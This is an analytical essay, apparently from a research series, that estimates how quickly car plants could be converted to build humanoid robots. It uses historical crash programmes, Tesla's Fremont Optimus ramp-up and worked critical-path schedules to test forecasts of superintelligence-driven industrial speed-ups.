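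GM and Ventec reused almost everything that usually takes a long time to set up. Ventec's ventilator was already in use, and the version for Kokomo was simpler because it left out several functions. The plant had spare space and a workforce used to assembling electronics. GM's buyers knew which suppliers could make the several hundred parts, and many of those suppliers had little other work because car plants had closed. Regulators had relaxed their rules for the emergency. Assembly was mostly manual, so there was no automated line to debug.

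Britain tried both new and existing designs. Dyson, which makes vacuum cleaners, designed a ventilator within weeks, but in April the government decided it no longer needed the machine. Nearly all the ventilators the British programme delivered were existing models or adaptations of them. This was partly because demand fell before Dyson's design was ready, so the design didn't necessarily fail.

BYD, a Chinese maker of cars and electronics, moved even faster with masks. In early February 2020 it decided to make them, about two weeks later it produced its first, and by mid-March it was making 5 million a day. Mask machines were scarce, so BYD's engineers built their own, making most of the parts in the company's workshops. This meant BYD didn't have to wait its turn with machine builders. Few companies have both the tool rooms and the thousands of engineers needed to do the same.

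Certification still delayed BYD abroad. In April, California ordered hundreds of millions of masks from the company, including a tight-fitting type that filters out fine particles. American officials did not accept BYD's application to certify that type in May, and approved it only in June. Although a mask is just a few layers of fabric with ear loops, approval took longer than designing the machines and starting production.

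### Shanghai and Louisville

Tesla's Shanghai factory is the usual example of a quick car plant. It went from groundbreaking in January 2019 to trial cars in eight months, according to Denain and Rivière, who put an equivalent Western project at two years or more, at least three times as long. Much of the apparent speed-up came from the location, because an ordinary new factory in China takes 10 to 12 months, only 1.25 to 1.5 times as long as Tesla's.

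Tesla's Shanghai factory made the Model 3, which the company had already learned, with difficulty, to build in California. In California, reaching 3,000 cars a week took about ten months from the first deliveries. Tesla reported that the Shanghai plant was capable of that rate around the end of 2019, about four months after the trial cars, though it had only just begun making its own battery packs. The second line therefore ramped up perhaps two and a half times as fast, a large saving that came from experience with the same car.

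Ford's plant in Louisville, Kentucky, is undergoing a proper conversion, from petrol cars to an electric pickup. Denain and Rivière write that it took 8 to 10 months, but their study appeared in April 2026, only about four months after the plant stopped making its old models, so their figure must be a planned duration. When Ford announced the project in August 2025, it promised to launch the truck in 2027. Even if Ford keeps to that schedule, the launch will come at least 17 months after the announcement, and the ramp-up will follow the launch.

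### From cars to robots at Fremont

Tesla's conversion at Fremont is closest to what the robot forecasts describe, but Tesla had unusually little to lose by closing its old lines. The Model S and Model X lines could make 100,000 cars a year, while sales had fallen to about 30,000, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes Optimus V3 reveal later this year* (2026). A company with a full order book would have more reason to keep its old line running until the new one was ready.

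The plan came before the January 2026 announcement that production of the cars would end. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) reported in October that Tesla planned a line for a million robots a year by the end of 2026. Even if Musk's latest forecast is right, the project will take at least two years from October 2025 to reach its planned rate.

Tesla probably ordered the equipment months before it built the last cars, though it does not seem to have published the date. Lars Moravy, Tesla's vice president of vehicle engineering, said in Wallstreetcn's *为了Optimus，特斯拉一口气要建40多条产线* that automation teams in Germany and the American Midwest built the line in modules, debugged it there, then took it apart and shipped it to Fremont. In July Tesla reported that it was installing the first line. If the equipment took 22 weeks from design to delivery, like the ordinary robot cell in the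 earlier example, work on it must have started by about February 2026. A full production line probably takes longer than one cell, so the real date may be earlier.

Moravy said that workers could in theory reassemble such a line in two or three days and have it running again within a week, partly because robots and the machines that make them are much smaller than their car industry equivalents. But when Moravy spoke, about 40 other lines were still to come, for actuators, limbs, torsos, batteries and other modules. Reassembling the main line in three days doesn't help much if the actuator line arrives three months later.

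Whether Tesla was late depends on which promise one uses.

| When Tesla spoke | Expected start of production |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built that year |
| January 2026 | Before the end of 2026 |
| April 2026 | Late July or August 2026 |
| July 2026 | Later in 2026 |
| October 2026 | Announced as begun |

techyes' *Tesla optimus gen 3 q1 2026 earnings* (2026) reports the January 2026 date from Tesla's results. Tesla met that date with more than two months to spare, but missed the April date by about two months and the 2025 forecast completely. Fortune (2026) notes that Tesla has often missed its production dates, and quotes Musk's warning that early output would be "agonizingly slow". Musk made the same point in July, in the call transcribed by AllMind AI, saying that a ramp-up gets harder as the number of new parts grows. By that measure, Optimus is the hardest product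 Tesla has tried to scale.

Tesla's Fremont factory was building Optimus robots well before the announced start of production. Lambert (2026) summarises The Information's figures for weekly output in *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize*.

| Period | Robots a week | Share of planned rate |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2026 | A few dozen | About 0.2% |
| August 2026 | Several hundred | About 2% |
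| Managers' aim for the end of 2026 | More than 1,000 | About 5% |
| Planned rate | About 20,000 | 100% |

Tesla was making hundreds of robots a week while it was still installing the automated lines for them, probably by using a pilot line that ClubAlfa (2026) reports was already operating at Fremont. Tesla also moved workers and engineers onto the robots from the old car lines, and dozens more from the Model Y. A pilot line lets a company sell or test its product early, but its output is weak evidence of how well the automated line will run, because people do much of the work by hand.

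Tesla has not published a total for the robots. Its production report for the third quarter listed 464,391 vehicles but did not list robots (Tesla, 2026). If output stayed between 300 and 500 a week from August to October, the plant would have made roughly 4,000 to 6,500 robots. Most of the robots have gone to testing, training and data collection. Lambert adds that they are not the version Tesla means to sell, which still has to meet stricter durability standards. *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that Tesla plans to start shipping robots to customers in 2027, at first for industrial work.

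Some suppliers had expected to be further along. The Chinese business outlet 第一财经 cites earlier reports that Tesla had told them to be ready for 1,000 robots a week by September and 2,000 to 2,500 by the end of the year. Tesla's managers may have wanted some slack or lowered their targets after the trouble with fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers whose quality slipped at higher volumes.

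Tesla's target of a million robots a year looks high for the floor space. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots a year per square foot, close to the 0.1 cars of a typical car plant. At those densities, a space that could produce 100,000 cars a year would produce about 90,000 robots, and Tesla plans eleven times that. Tesla may well exceed the estimated density for robots, because the estimate is based on one small factory's target rather than its output, and a robot takes up much less room than a car. But nobody has yet shown that a converted car line can make robots at close to the density Tesla plans.

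Some press coverage made the conversion look much faster than it was. *Tesla's EV platform powers Optimus scale production edge* (Liao, 2026) described the 46 days of demolition as the whole retooling.

### What the quick cases have in common

The next table puts the cases side by side. For Fremont, the start is the announcement of January 2026.

| Case | Start to first unit | Start to high output | What already existed |
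|---|---|---|---|
| BYD masks | 2 weeks | 5 to 6 weeks | Product design, tool rooms, engineers |
| GM and Ventec ventilators | 4 weeks | About 5 months to deliver 30,000 | Product design, suppliers, building, staff |
| GM naval aircraft | 7 months | About 2 years or more | Product designs, buildings, staff |
| Tesla Shanghai | 8 months | About 12 months | Product design, experience of an earlier line |
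| Tesla Fremont | 9 months | At least 21 months | Building, staff, a pilot line |
| Willow Run | 17 months | About 3 years | Product design |

All these organisations were in a hurry, so urgency can't explain why some took weeks and others took years. The product's complexity and how much of it had already been designed and tested explain more. The fastest programmes made something simple or already proven, mostly by hand or on machines they could build themselves. At Willow Run and Fremont, the product was still changing when production began. Willow Run's ramp-up took about a year and a half, and Fremont's is already set to be the longest of the recent cases.

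If a superintelligence could design a robot as thoroughly worked out as Ventec's ventilator was in March 2020, a plant might start making it within weeks. But the ventilator was dependable partly because real patients had used it, which takes time that thinking can't replace. The schedules were also short because suppliers had idle machines, and a hundred plants converting at once would find far fewer of them.

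Urgency alone seems to speed up work by a factor of two to three at most when the product is complicated. The rebuilding of the Santa Monica Freeway, the shorter shutdowns at nuclear plants, and Shanghai compared with Western factories were all in that range. People achieved these speed-ups mainly with extra shifts, early preparation and the power to jump queues. A superintelligent planner would start from there, and some of its savings would overlap with those gains. For example, it couldn't save time by adding a night shift to foundation work that already had one.

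### Failures and records

People remember crash programmes that worked. Accounts of wartime production still cite the *Robert E. Peary*, a cargo ship that an American shipyard launched in November 1942, less than five days after laying its keel. Workers had built large sections of the ship beforehand, and the yard never sustained that pace. A typical ship of the class took more than a month, even once the yards were well practised.

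In 1942, GM's Fisher Body division proposed a fighter called the P-75. To save time, its engineers planned to combine parts of aircraft already in production, including the wings of one, the tail of another and the landing gear of a third. Qualified parts are attractive for a robot for the same reason. The Army provisionally ordered 2,500. The aircraft flew in late 1943 but performed badly, even though the parts had each worked well on their own. The engineers had to redesign much of it, and the Army cancelled the order in 1944 after GM had built 14.

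A company could struggle to produce even a proven design. The Navy asked the aircraft maker Brewster to build the Corsair fighter, which two other companies were making successfully. Brewster was so badly managed that the Navy took control of the company in 1942 and cancelled the contract in 1944, after Brewster had delivered 735 aircraft.

Leaving out slow or failed programmes can make forecasts much too optimistic. Suppose the durations of 20 crash programmes are normally distributed, with a mean of 18 months and a standard deviation of 5 months. The fastest would typically finish in under 9 months. A forecaster who had heard only of that one would expect the next programme to take about half as long as it probably will, and would overlook those that never reached volume production, such as the P-75.

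## A worked schedule for turning a car plant over to robots

Suppose a car company has a working prototype of a humanoid robot and decides to mass-produce it in one of its existing plants. The schedule below runs from that decision until the plant reaches its planned rate of output. The numbers are illustrative, and "tooling" means the dies, machines and automated cells made for the new line.

| Stage | Months | Thinking | Waiting | Moving | Making | Testing |
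|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Tooling | 9 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Installation | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ramp-up | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |

These four stages follow one another. Two other jobs run alongside them. Supplier qualification takes 8 months (3 of thinking, 3 of making and 2 of testing), and training the workforce takes 3. Both can start once the design is ready, and both must end before the ramp-up begins. The length of the project is therefore

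total = design + the longest of (tooling + installation, qualification, training) + ramp-up

In the ordinary schedule, tooling and installation take 13 months together, so qualification finishes with five months to spare.

Most of these inputs fit the evidence on each stage. Nine months for tooling is slightly more than an average American shop needed for one large die, but this plant needs a whole line. Four months for installation is close to the 127 days in the earlier one-shift example. Eight months for qualification is within the range Laifual reports for its reducers. Eight months would be very short for designing a robot from scratch, so the schedule starts from a working prototype.

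The length of the ramp-up is harder to choose. Tesla took about a year to ramp up the Model 3 in California but only about four months in Shanghai. According to Electrek, its Cybertruck took more than a year to go from first production to meaningful volume, and Musk expects at least a year for Optimus too. Twelve months is therefore at the short end for a new product.

This schedule probably overstates how much time faster thinking would save, because thinking fills half of the ramp-up. In the earlier debugging example, diagnosis took only 4 days of each 14-day round, or 29%.

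### Four ways to shorten it

The next table makes the project faster in four steps, each of which keeps the savings from the one before.

| Stage (months) | Ordinary | Instant thinking | No waiting either | Faster physical work | Simpler robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Tooling | 9 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Installation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Extra wait for qualification | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
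| Ramp-up | 12 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Total | 33 | 19 | 16 | 9.5 | 7.2 |
| Speed-up | 1 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

Instant thinking removes 14 months from the schedule but doesn't double the speed. If diagnosis filled only 29% of the ramp-up, the total would be 21.6 months rather than 19, and the speed-up would be a factor of 1.5.

Next, toolmakers put the company's orders first, and inspectors arrive on the day the line is ready. Removing these waits saves three months, but only for a single plant.

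Crews and machine shops halve the making time by working around the clock. This estimate is slightly more cautious than the earlier installation example, in which three shifts cut each step to 40% of its usual length. The planner also halves the ramp-up trials by choosing better experiments and spotting faults from early warning signs. The second halving is much less certain for a robot with so many new parts.

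Finally, engineers redesign the robot around machines that the plant and its suppliers already have. Familiar parts need half as much prototype testing, the plant needs half as much new tooling, and the ramp-up needs a tenth fewer trials. These four stages add up to 6.7 months, a speed-up of 4.9. But the reducers still have to pass their tests, so qualification takes 3.5 months and ends at month 4.5. That is half a month after the line is ready, so the project takes 7.2 months.

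Using existing technology doesn't always save time. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, the economist Edwin Mansfield (1988) asked 60 large companies about products they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. Japanese companies took about 25% less time and spent about half as much when a product was based on technology from outside the company rather than their own. American companies took almost as long with outside technology as with their own, because they developed the product faster but took at least as long to bring it to market. The time saved by developing a robot from familiar parts could be lost in the same way.

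### How the critical path moves

Sorting the critical path by kind of time shows why each saving leaves less for faster thinking to do.

| Months on the critical path | Thinking | Waiting | Moving | Making | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Instant thinking | 0 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| No waiting either | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Faster physical work | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
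| Simpler robot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.7 |

At first, thinking takes up 42% of the critical path and testing 24%, but by the end testing takes up 79%. In the first four columns of the schedule, the path runs from design through tooling and installation to the ramp-up. With the simpler robot, it runs through the supplier's samples and life tests instead. Installing the line a week faster would then save no time, but using a reducer that the customer had already approved would save half a month.

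The project also loses its safety margin. Qualification has five spare months in the ordinary schedule, six with instant thinking, three when waiting is also eliminated, one with faster physical work, and none with the simpler robot. Suppose an important supplier's first samples fail and it has to make and test new ones. In the ordinary schedule, this takes five months and doesn't delay the launch. With the simpler robot, it takes only 3.5 months but delays the launch by the same amount, so the project takes 10.7 months instead of 7.2.

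### Which assumptions matter most

The table below starts from the fastest schedule and changes one thing at a time. It measures every speed-up against the ordinary 33 months.

| Change to the fastest schedule | Total (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 | 4.6 |
| Thinking is ten times as fast, not instant | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| Making takes as long as usual | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Engineers don't simplify the robot | 9.5 | 3.5 |
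| Waiting takes as long as usual | 9.7 | 3.4 |
| Ramp-up trials don't halve | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| An important supplier fails once | 10.7 | 3.1 |
| New switchgear takes 10 months to arrive | 13.7 | 2.4 |
| Thinking takes as long as usual | 22.2 | 1.5 |

Faster thinking matters far more than any other single improvement. Without it, the other four together make the project only 1.5 times as fast, but instant thinking alone makes it only 1.7 times as fast. Getting close to a fivefold speed-up requires almost everything to go right, because losing any one of the other four improvements cuts the speed-up to between 3.3 and 3.6 times.

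As in the installation example, late switchgear can undo most of the gain. If the company orders it when the design is finished, it arrives at month 18 of the ordinary schedule, three months before the ramp-up is due to start. In the fastest schedule, the rest of the line is ready at month 4 but stands idle until the switchgear arrives at month 11. A good planner would order the switchgear on the first day, but that would save only one month.

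The length of the ramp-up has little effect on the speed-up, as long as the shares of thinking and testing stay the same. With an 8-month ramp-up, the ordinary project takes 29 months and the fastest takes 6.3, so the speed-up is still 4.6.

### If the stages overlap

In practice the stages overlap. Suppose that each stage, and qualification too, can start when the stage before it is three-quarters done.

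| Schedule | One after another (months) | Speed-up | Overlapping (months) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33 | 1 | 27.8 | 1 |
| Instant thinking | 19 | 1.7 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| No waiting either | 16 | 2.1 | 13.5 | 2.1 |
| Faster physical work | 9.5 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| Simpler robot | 7.2 | 4.6 | 7.0 | 4.0 |

Overlapping the stages saves the ordinary project more than five months but the fastest project only about a week, because the fastest project's line is already waiting for the reducers. So the speed-up falls from 4.6 to 4.0. Comparing the overlapping fast schedule with an ordinary schedule whose stages run one after another would give 4.7, but it would credit the AI with overlapping the stages, which human managers already do.

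The overlapping baseline is also more realistic. Its tooling and installation together take just under 11 months, close to Denain and Rivière's 6 to 10 months, and its total of about 28 months is not far from the two years or more at Fremont.

Toolmakers who start early may have to scrap steel they have already cut if the design changes in its last quarter. An AI whose designs rarely changed could overlap the stages much more than people do, which might recover some of the lost speed-up.

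### What it costs to hurry

Economists describe the trade-off between time and cost with an elasticity, the percentage by which a project's cost rises when its duration falls by 1%. If the elasticity stays the same throughout, then

cost = ordinary cost × speed-up^elasticity

A project that goes 4.6 times as fast costs 2.1 times as much if the elasticity is 0.5, and 4.6 times as much if it is 1.

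In *The Time-Cost Trade-Off Function, Overlapping Stages, and the Timing Decision* (1971), Mansfield, Rapoport and colleagues studied this relationship for 29 new products, using managers' estimates to work out how fast each project should have gone to earn the highest expected profit. In *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* (1977), David Teece did something similar for 20 projects that set up factories abroad with American technology. Shorter schedules cost more. Cutting the schedule by a given percentage raised costs by a larger percentage when the project was large or nobody had yet commercialised the technology, and both would be true of a first humanoid factory.

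The elasticity probably also rises as a project gets shorter. Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, explain this as diminishing returns to other inputs when time is held fixed. A student on a one-year business course may learn less than one on a two-year course, even with twice as much of everything else. Likewise, a company that runs a crash research programme, spending at twice the rate for half as long, usually learns less than it would have from the slower one.

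One reason for this is that engineers who run trials in parallel pay for some that an earlier result would have made unnecessary. Suppose they have five possible designs for a finger joint, each with a 50% chance of working, and each trial takes a month and costs $1 million. If they try one at a time and stop at the first success, they need 1.9 months and $1.9 million on average. If they try all five at once, they finish in one month but spend $5 million, so they go 1.9 times as fast for 2.6 times the money. The chance that at least one design works is 97% either way.

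Dierickx and Cool's argument applies less to thinking done by an AI. People learn slowly and get in each other's way, while a company can run many copies of an AI on different parts of a design. Diminishing returns would still apply in the crowded plant and on the test rigs, which take up most of the time in the fast schedules.

There is also evidence that many projects could be both faster and cheaper. *Time compression (dis)economies* (Hawk and Pacheco-de-Almeida, 2018) analysed 459 oil and gas investments from 1997 to 2010 and estimated that companies could have saved an average of $6.3 million per project by finishing a month sooner. Going faster would have raised costs in only 12% of the projects. In robotics, Mansfield's 1988 article found that Japanese companies developed a new industrial robot 20 to 30% faster than American companies did, while using about 10% fewer resources.

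These findings are consistent if cost first falls and then rises as a project gets faster. In a slow, badly organised project, money goes on idle staff and repeated work, so a better planner can save both time and money. Once that waste is gone, each further month saved costs more than the last.

Instant thinking should be cheap, because the company pays for computing but needs fewer engineers. A simpler robot may also save money, though customers may pay less for it. Jumping queues and working around the clock are the expensive improvements.

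For a rough estimate of what the night shifts cost, suppose the seven months of making require 1,000 people at $10,000 each a month, or $70 million in all. Three shifts would finish in 3.5 months but need 3,000 people, which would cost $105 million, or about $122 million if the evening and night shifts earn 25% extra. The company would pay about $52 million more to save 3.5 months, or $15 million for each month saved. Tesla plans to make about 87,000 robots a month, so the extra shifts would pay for themselves if each robot earned a profit of more than about $170.

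That assumes customers want the robots as soon as the line can make them. According to 易, Tesla first plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks and collect training data. Such a company has less reason to pay for a faster line, unless its engineers need the extra robots to make the AI work.

There is also a limit to how much extra spending can speed up the work. Davidson and Hadshar consider doubling the number of robots in five months, which would mean building new factories in weeks rather than one to two years. They expect very large cost penalties and think it would probably require significant new technology. At a doubling time of two years, they expect the penalties to be small.

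### Redoing the calculation for another plant

The same method works for any plant with a schedule that lists which tasks depend on which. A planner first finds the critical path, then sorts only the time on that path into thinking, making, moving, testing and waiting. After shortening each kind of time, the planner works out the critical path again.

Suppose a second plant converts to a robot that the company already makes elsewhere. Design takes 1 month, because engineers only have to adapt the line to the building, and approving the suppliers' extra capacity takes 3. Tooling still takes 9 months and installation 4, and the ramp-up takes 4, as in Shanghai. The ordinary total is 1 + 9 + 4 + 4 = 18 months.

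If thinking takes up the same share of each stage as before, instant thinking cuts this to 13.3 months, a speed-up of only 1.4. Removing the waiting and speeding up the physical work as well cuts it to 5.8 months, a speed-up of 3.1. Both speed-ups are lower than at the first plant, even though the second plant finishes much sooner, because most of the thinking was already done for the first plant, so a superintelligence has less time left to save.

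The waiting times need the most care when this schedule is applied to many plants. Two months in the toolmakers' queue may be right for one company in a quiet year, but if a wave of conversions raised the wait to 18 months, the first plant's ordinary project would take 49 months. Its fastest schedule would grow from 7.2 months to nearly 25, even with every other improvement in place.

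## What the fast-build scenarios assume, and how the claims hold up

Forecasters who expect a very fast build-up of robots measure speed in different ways. Some estimate how long it takes to convert a plant, while others estimate how fast an industry's output grows or how soon the number of robots in the world doubles. These claims need separate tests, because a speed-up that is plausible for one plant may be implausible for a whole industry.

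### The forecasts and their reasoning

In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where governments waive red tape and a superintelligence directs workers through phones and glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in an appendix that the zones would convert existing factories, as countries did in the Second World War, but about five times as fast because a million superintelligences would manage the work. They say this speed estimate allows for bottlenecks, but they don't show how much each one would slow the work.

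The fast-build scenario also includes an estimate of how fast the robot economy could then grow. It starts from the observation that a modern car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. At the Empire State Building's weight per square foot, Tesla's Shanghai factory would weigh at most about 600,000 tons. It makes 1.5 million tons of cars a year, so it produces its own weight in about five months. This is a crude guide, because a ton of machine tools takes much more precise work than a ton of car. The scenario uses a doubling time of about a year.

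A forecast from January 2025 describes the conversion in more detail. A superintelligence would study two decades of data from car and robot makers and, within a week, produce a plan for refitting existing factories to make about a million robots a year. Carrying out the plan would take six months. Output would reach a billion robots a year about a year after superintelligence arrived.

Todd guesses in *How quickly could robots scale up* that a build-up with superintelligent help could go 2 to 10 times as fast as anything in history. Part of that gain would come from AI managing factory construction and part from the first robots building more factories day and night, so the range doesn't estimate what planning alone could do.

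Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how soon the number of robots would double. The first starts from American manufacturing, which produces about half the value of its buildings and equipment each year and so would need about two years to reproduce them. Superhuman management might make this two to four times as fast, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less. The second is based on how soon a robot would pay for itself. A $100,000 robot that does the work of six labourers on $40,000 a year earns back its cost in five months. But doubling the number of robots would also require new factories, which cost more to build quickly. After allowing for that and for cheap AI engineers, they again get about a year. Their appendix gives a more cautious estimate of a few years for the first doubling, compared with six years for the most recent one.

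In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, uses government data on what American industries buy from one another. Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included.

These forecasts are not independent. Kokotajlo and colleagues refer readers to Forethought's work for an account they basically agree with, and Davidson and Hadshar thank Binder for suggesting their first method. The forecasts' agreement on a doubling time of about a year is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasts would be.

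*AI 2027* still contains the fivefold guess, although Kokotajlo's team has changed its dates for the AI. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now think that AI able to replace human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. If it does, about a year would remain to reach a million robots a month by the end of 2028. The same team also wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommended scenario, not a forecast, in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040. In May 2026 Binder moderately lowered the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts on which the article is based.

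### One plant at five times the wartime pace

Dividing wartime durations by five shows what the claim of Kokotajlo and colleagues would require of a single plant.

| Case | Start to first unit | Start to high output |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of GM's time for naval aircraft | 6 weeks | 5 months |
| A fifth of Willow Run's time | 3½ months | 7 months |
| Fastest worked schedule for a robot plant | 4½ months | 7 months |

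Only with Willow Run as the baseline, not GM's conversion, does the fastest worked schedule reach its planned rate about as soon as the claim requires. It is slower to produce its first unit with either baseline. GM's conversion is the fairer baseline, because Willow Run was a new plant.

The baseline also affects the size of the speedup. The worked schedule is 4.6 times as fast as an ordinary project today, but wartime managers were already running night shifts and jumping queues. If human managers did the same in the worked schedule, removing the waiting and halving the making time, they would finish in 26.5 months rather than 33. The superintelligent planner is only 3.7 times as fast as that. Five times the wartime pace is therefore a bolder claim than five times today's ordinary pace.

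The six-month forecast looks more plausible as a duration than as a speed-up. Tesla plans capacity for a million robots a year at Fremont, so one large plant would be enough. The fastest worked schedule takes just over seven months, and a robot that is simpler to make or a shorter life test might cut that to six. But six months is close to the best case. One failed supplier would extend the project to almost 11 months, and late switchgear would extend it to almost 14.

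The same forecaster regards five times human speed as a lower limit, because a superintelligence might invent far faster ways of making things, such as machines that build with individual molecules. Nobody can rule out such inventions, but a lower limit also has to hold when something goes wrong, and the worked schedule is only 2.4 times as fast as usual if the switchgear arrives late.

### A million robots a month

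Building a million robots a month would take about 12 lines like Fremont's, each running at its planned rate. If Tesla's plans are too ambitious and robots need as much floor space as Denain and Rivière estimate, it would take about 30 factories the size of Tesla's in Shanghai. The world has far more car plants than that, so floor space would not be the main limit.

The scenario's figures are also consistent with each other. A million robots a month is about 240 times the rate at which TrendForce expects companies to ship humanoids in 2026, or almost eight doublings. American fighter production in the war doubled every eight months. At that pace, the increase would take more than five years, and at five times that pace it would take 13 months.

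But the scenario introduces the special zones after mid-2028, which leaves only about six months for the conversions. Most of the plants would have to convert at once, so few could learn from the first one's mistakes. Denain and Rivière point out that until new factories open, robot output cannot grow much faster than its current trend, a doubling about every three years across all types of robot. They consider it plausible that an industry run by human managers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year in 2030, about three years after a surge in demand. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect 12 million robots a year, which is within that range, but after one year at most, so the industry would have to expand about three times as fast.

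Reducers are the hardest part of this. Even if supply doubles by 2028 as planned, it will be enough for only about a million humanoids a year. Reaching 12 million would take another twelvefold increase. To do this in a year, reducer makers would have to double their output every 3.3 months, about four times as fast as American machine tool makers did at the start of the war. They would also need more precision machines from other companies, and those companies would have to expand first.

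The robots in the scenario don't all have to be humanoids, and a wheeled machine with simple grippers needs fewer precision joints. But changing the shape has limited benefit, since Denain and Rivière find that reducers would also limit production of four-legged robots, to about 750,000 a year. A superintelligence would probably help the scenario more by designing a good joint without a precision reducer than by halving the time it takes to convert car plants.

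### A billion robots a year from car plants

Todd estimates how many robots the car industry could build by comparing weights. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kg each they weigh 135 billion kg. If factories converted half of that capacity to making 80 kg robots, they could make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. Todd thinks the conversion could take less than five years.

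At Denain and Rivière's production densities, the floor space used to make 90 million cars could produce about 80 million robots, a tenth of Todd's figure. At the density Tesla plans for Fremont, the same space could produce about 900 million, close to Todd's figure. The Fremont ramp-up is therefore a useful test of Todd's estimate, though so far Tesla has reached only a few per cent of its planned rate.

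Todd was aiming for the right order of magnitude, and asked people who know manufacturing to check the estimate. Weight leaves out most of what makes a robot difficult to build. A 20 kg steel door panel needs a few strokes of a press, but 20 kg of finger joints needs thousands of precise cuts.

The January 2025 forecast also reaches a billion robots a year, but as soon as about a year after superintelligence arrives. That would take a thousand production lines like Fremont's, and it is 2,000 times as many robots as today's reducer supply allows. The same forecaster's estimate of six months to reach the first million a year is much easier to believe. Reaching a billion depends on new manufacturing methods, or on robots that build most of the factories.

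### SpaceX and other fast companies

The January 2025 forecaster's best argument compares two rocket companies. SpaceX seems to get things done about five times as fast as Blue Origin, and physical bottlenecks can't explain the difference because both companies face the same physics. If a superintelligence were at least as far ahead of Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, as Musk is ahead of typical competitors, it should be much faster still. It could also copy itself, while Musk's companies have a limited number of people who think at human speed.

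The argument shows that a company can be much slower than physics requires, but the size of the gap depends on the measure. SpaceX reached orbit about six years after its founding, while Blue Origin took about 24, roughly four times as long. In 2025 SpaceX made more than 150 orbital launches and Blue Origin made two. The gap is much smaller for their large rockets. SpaceX's Falcon Heavy flew nearly seven years after its announcement and Blue Origin's New Glenn a little over eight, so SpaceX was only 1.2 times as fast. Blue Origin also spent years on short tourist flights to the edge of space, so it wasn't always trying to reach orbit quickly.

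Much of SpaceX's lead came from building and testing more, rather than from faster thinking. It built rockets quickly, launched them and learned from the failures, which included its first three attempts to reach orbit. A superintelligence could choose the same approach from the start and might need fewer failures, but somebody would still have to build each rocket.

Musk also runs car factories, which are a more direct comparison.

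| Faster case | Compared with | How many times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, founding to orbit | Blue Origin | About 4 |
| New Chinese electric-car makers, concept to launch | Other car makers | 1.7 to 2.1 |
| Japanese die shops, one die | American die shops | 1.8 |
| Tesla Fremont, last car to start of production | Usual retooling of an American assembly plant | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Tesla Shanghai, groundbreaking to trial cars | Usual new factory in China | 1.25 to 1.5 |

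With factories, Musk is at most about twice as fast as ordinary companies. Suppose a superintelligence were faster than Musk by the same factor that Musk is faster than an ordinary company. If that factor were 1.5, the superintelligence would be 2.25 times as fast as the ordinary company, and if it were 5, 25 times as fast. The factory figures are better evidence about retooling, but they compare competent companies with one another, and a superintelligence may be further ahead of Musk than Musk is of other car makers.

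Gonçalo Pacheco-de-Almeida, Ashton Hawk and Bernard Yeung have studied oil and gas companies that build similar plants, and treat the ability to finish a project sooner than competitors at the same cost as a lasting strength of some firms. This also supports the idea that organisation matters. But a firm may finish early because its managers plan better, know their contractors better or have built the same plant more often, and its record alone isn't enough to determine which.

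*The AI Industrial Explosion* uses productivity research to estimate how much of such gaps AI could close. Plants near the top of a typical American manufacturing industry get about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Management, research, computing and staff education explain only about a third of the spread between plants. The rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement errors, which a better manager couldn't copy. Closing a third of the gap would make the average plant roughly 12% more productive, far less than the threefold gain that Davidson and Hadshar assume for better-run organisations. These figures measure productivity rather than speed, and a planner might shorten a project by more than it raises output.

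### Tasks that stay slow

Sceptics argue that a few slow tasks can hold back everything else. The economists Jones and Tonetti call these tasks weak links. In their model, output still depends on the slowly improving tasks that people do, even when fast-improving machines do most tasks. Their draft is very preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation spreads, so its numbers may change.

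The strength of this effect depends on how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with σ below 1, if tasks with a share f of the work become instant, the largest possible gain is

gain = (1/(1 − f))^(σ/(1 − σ))

When σ is 0.5, this is the limit in Amdahl's law. If AI makes 95% of the work instant, output can rise 20-fold when σ is 0.5, but only 2.7-fold when σ is 0.25. When σ is zero, output doesn't rise at all, just as a car plant that has run out of wheels can't finish more cars by getting more engines.

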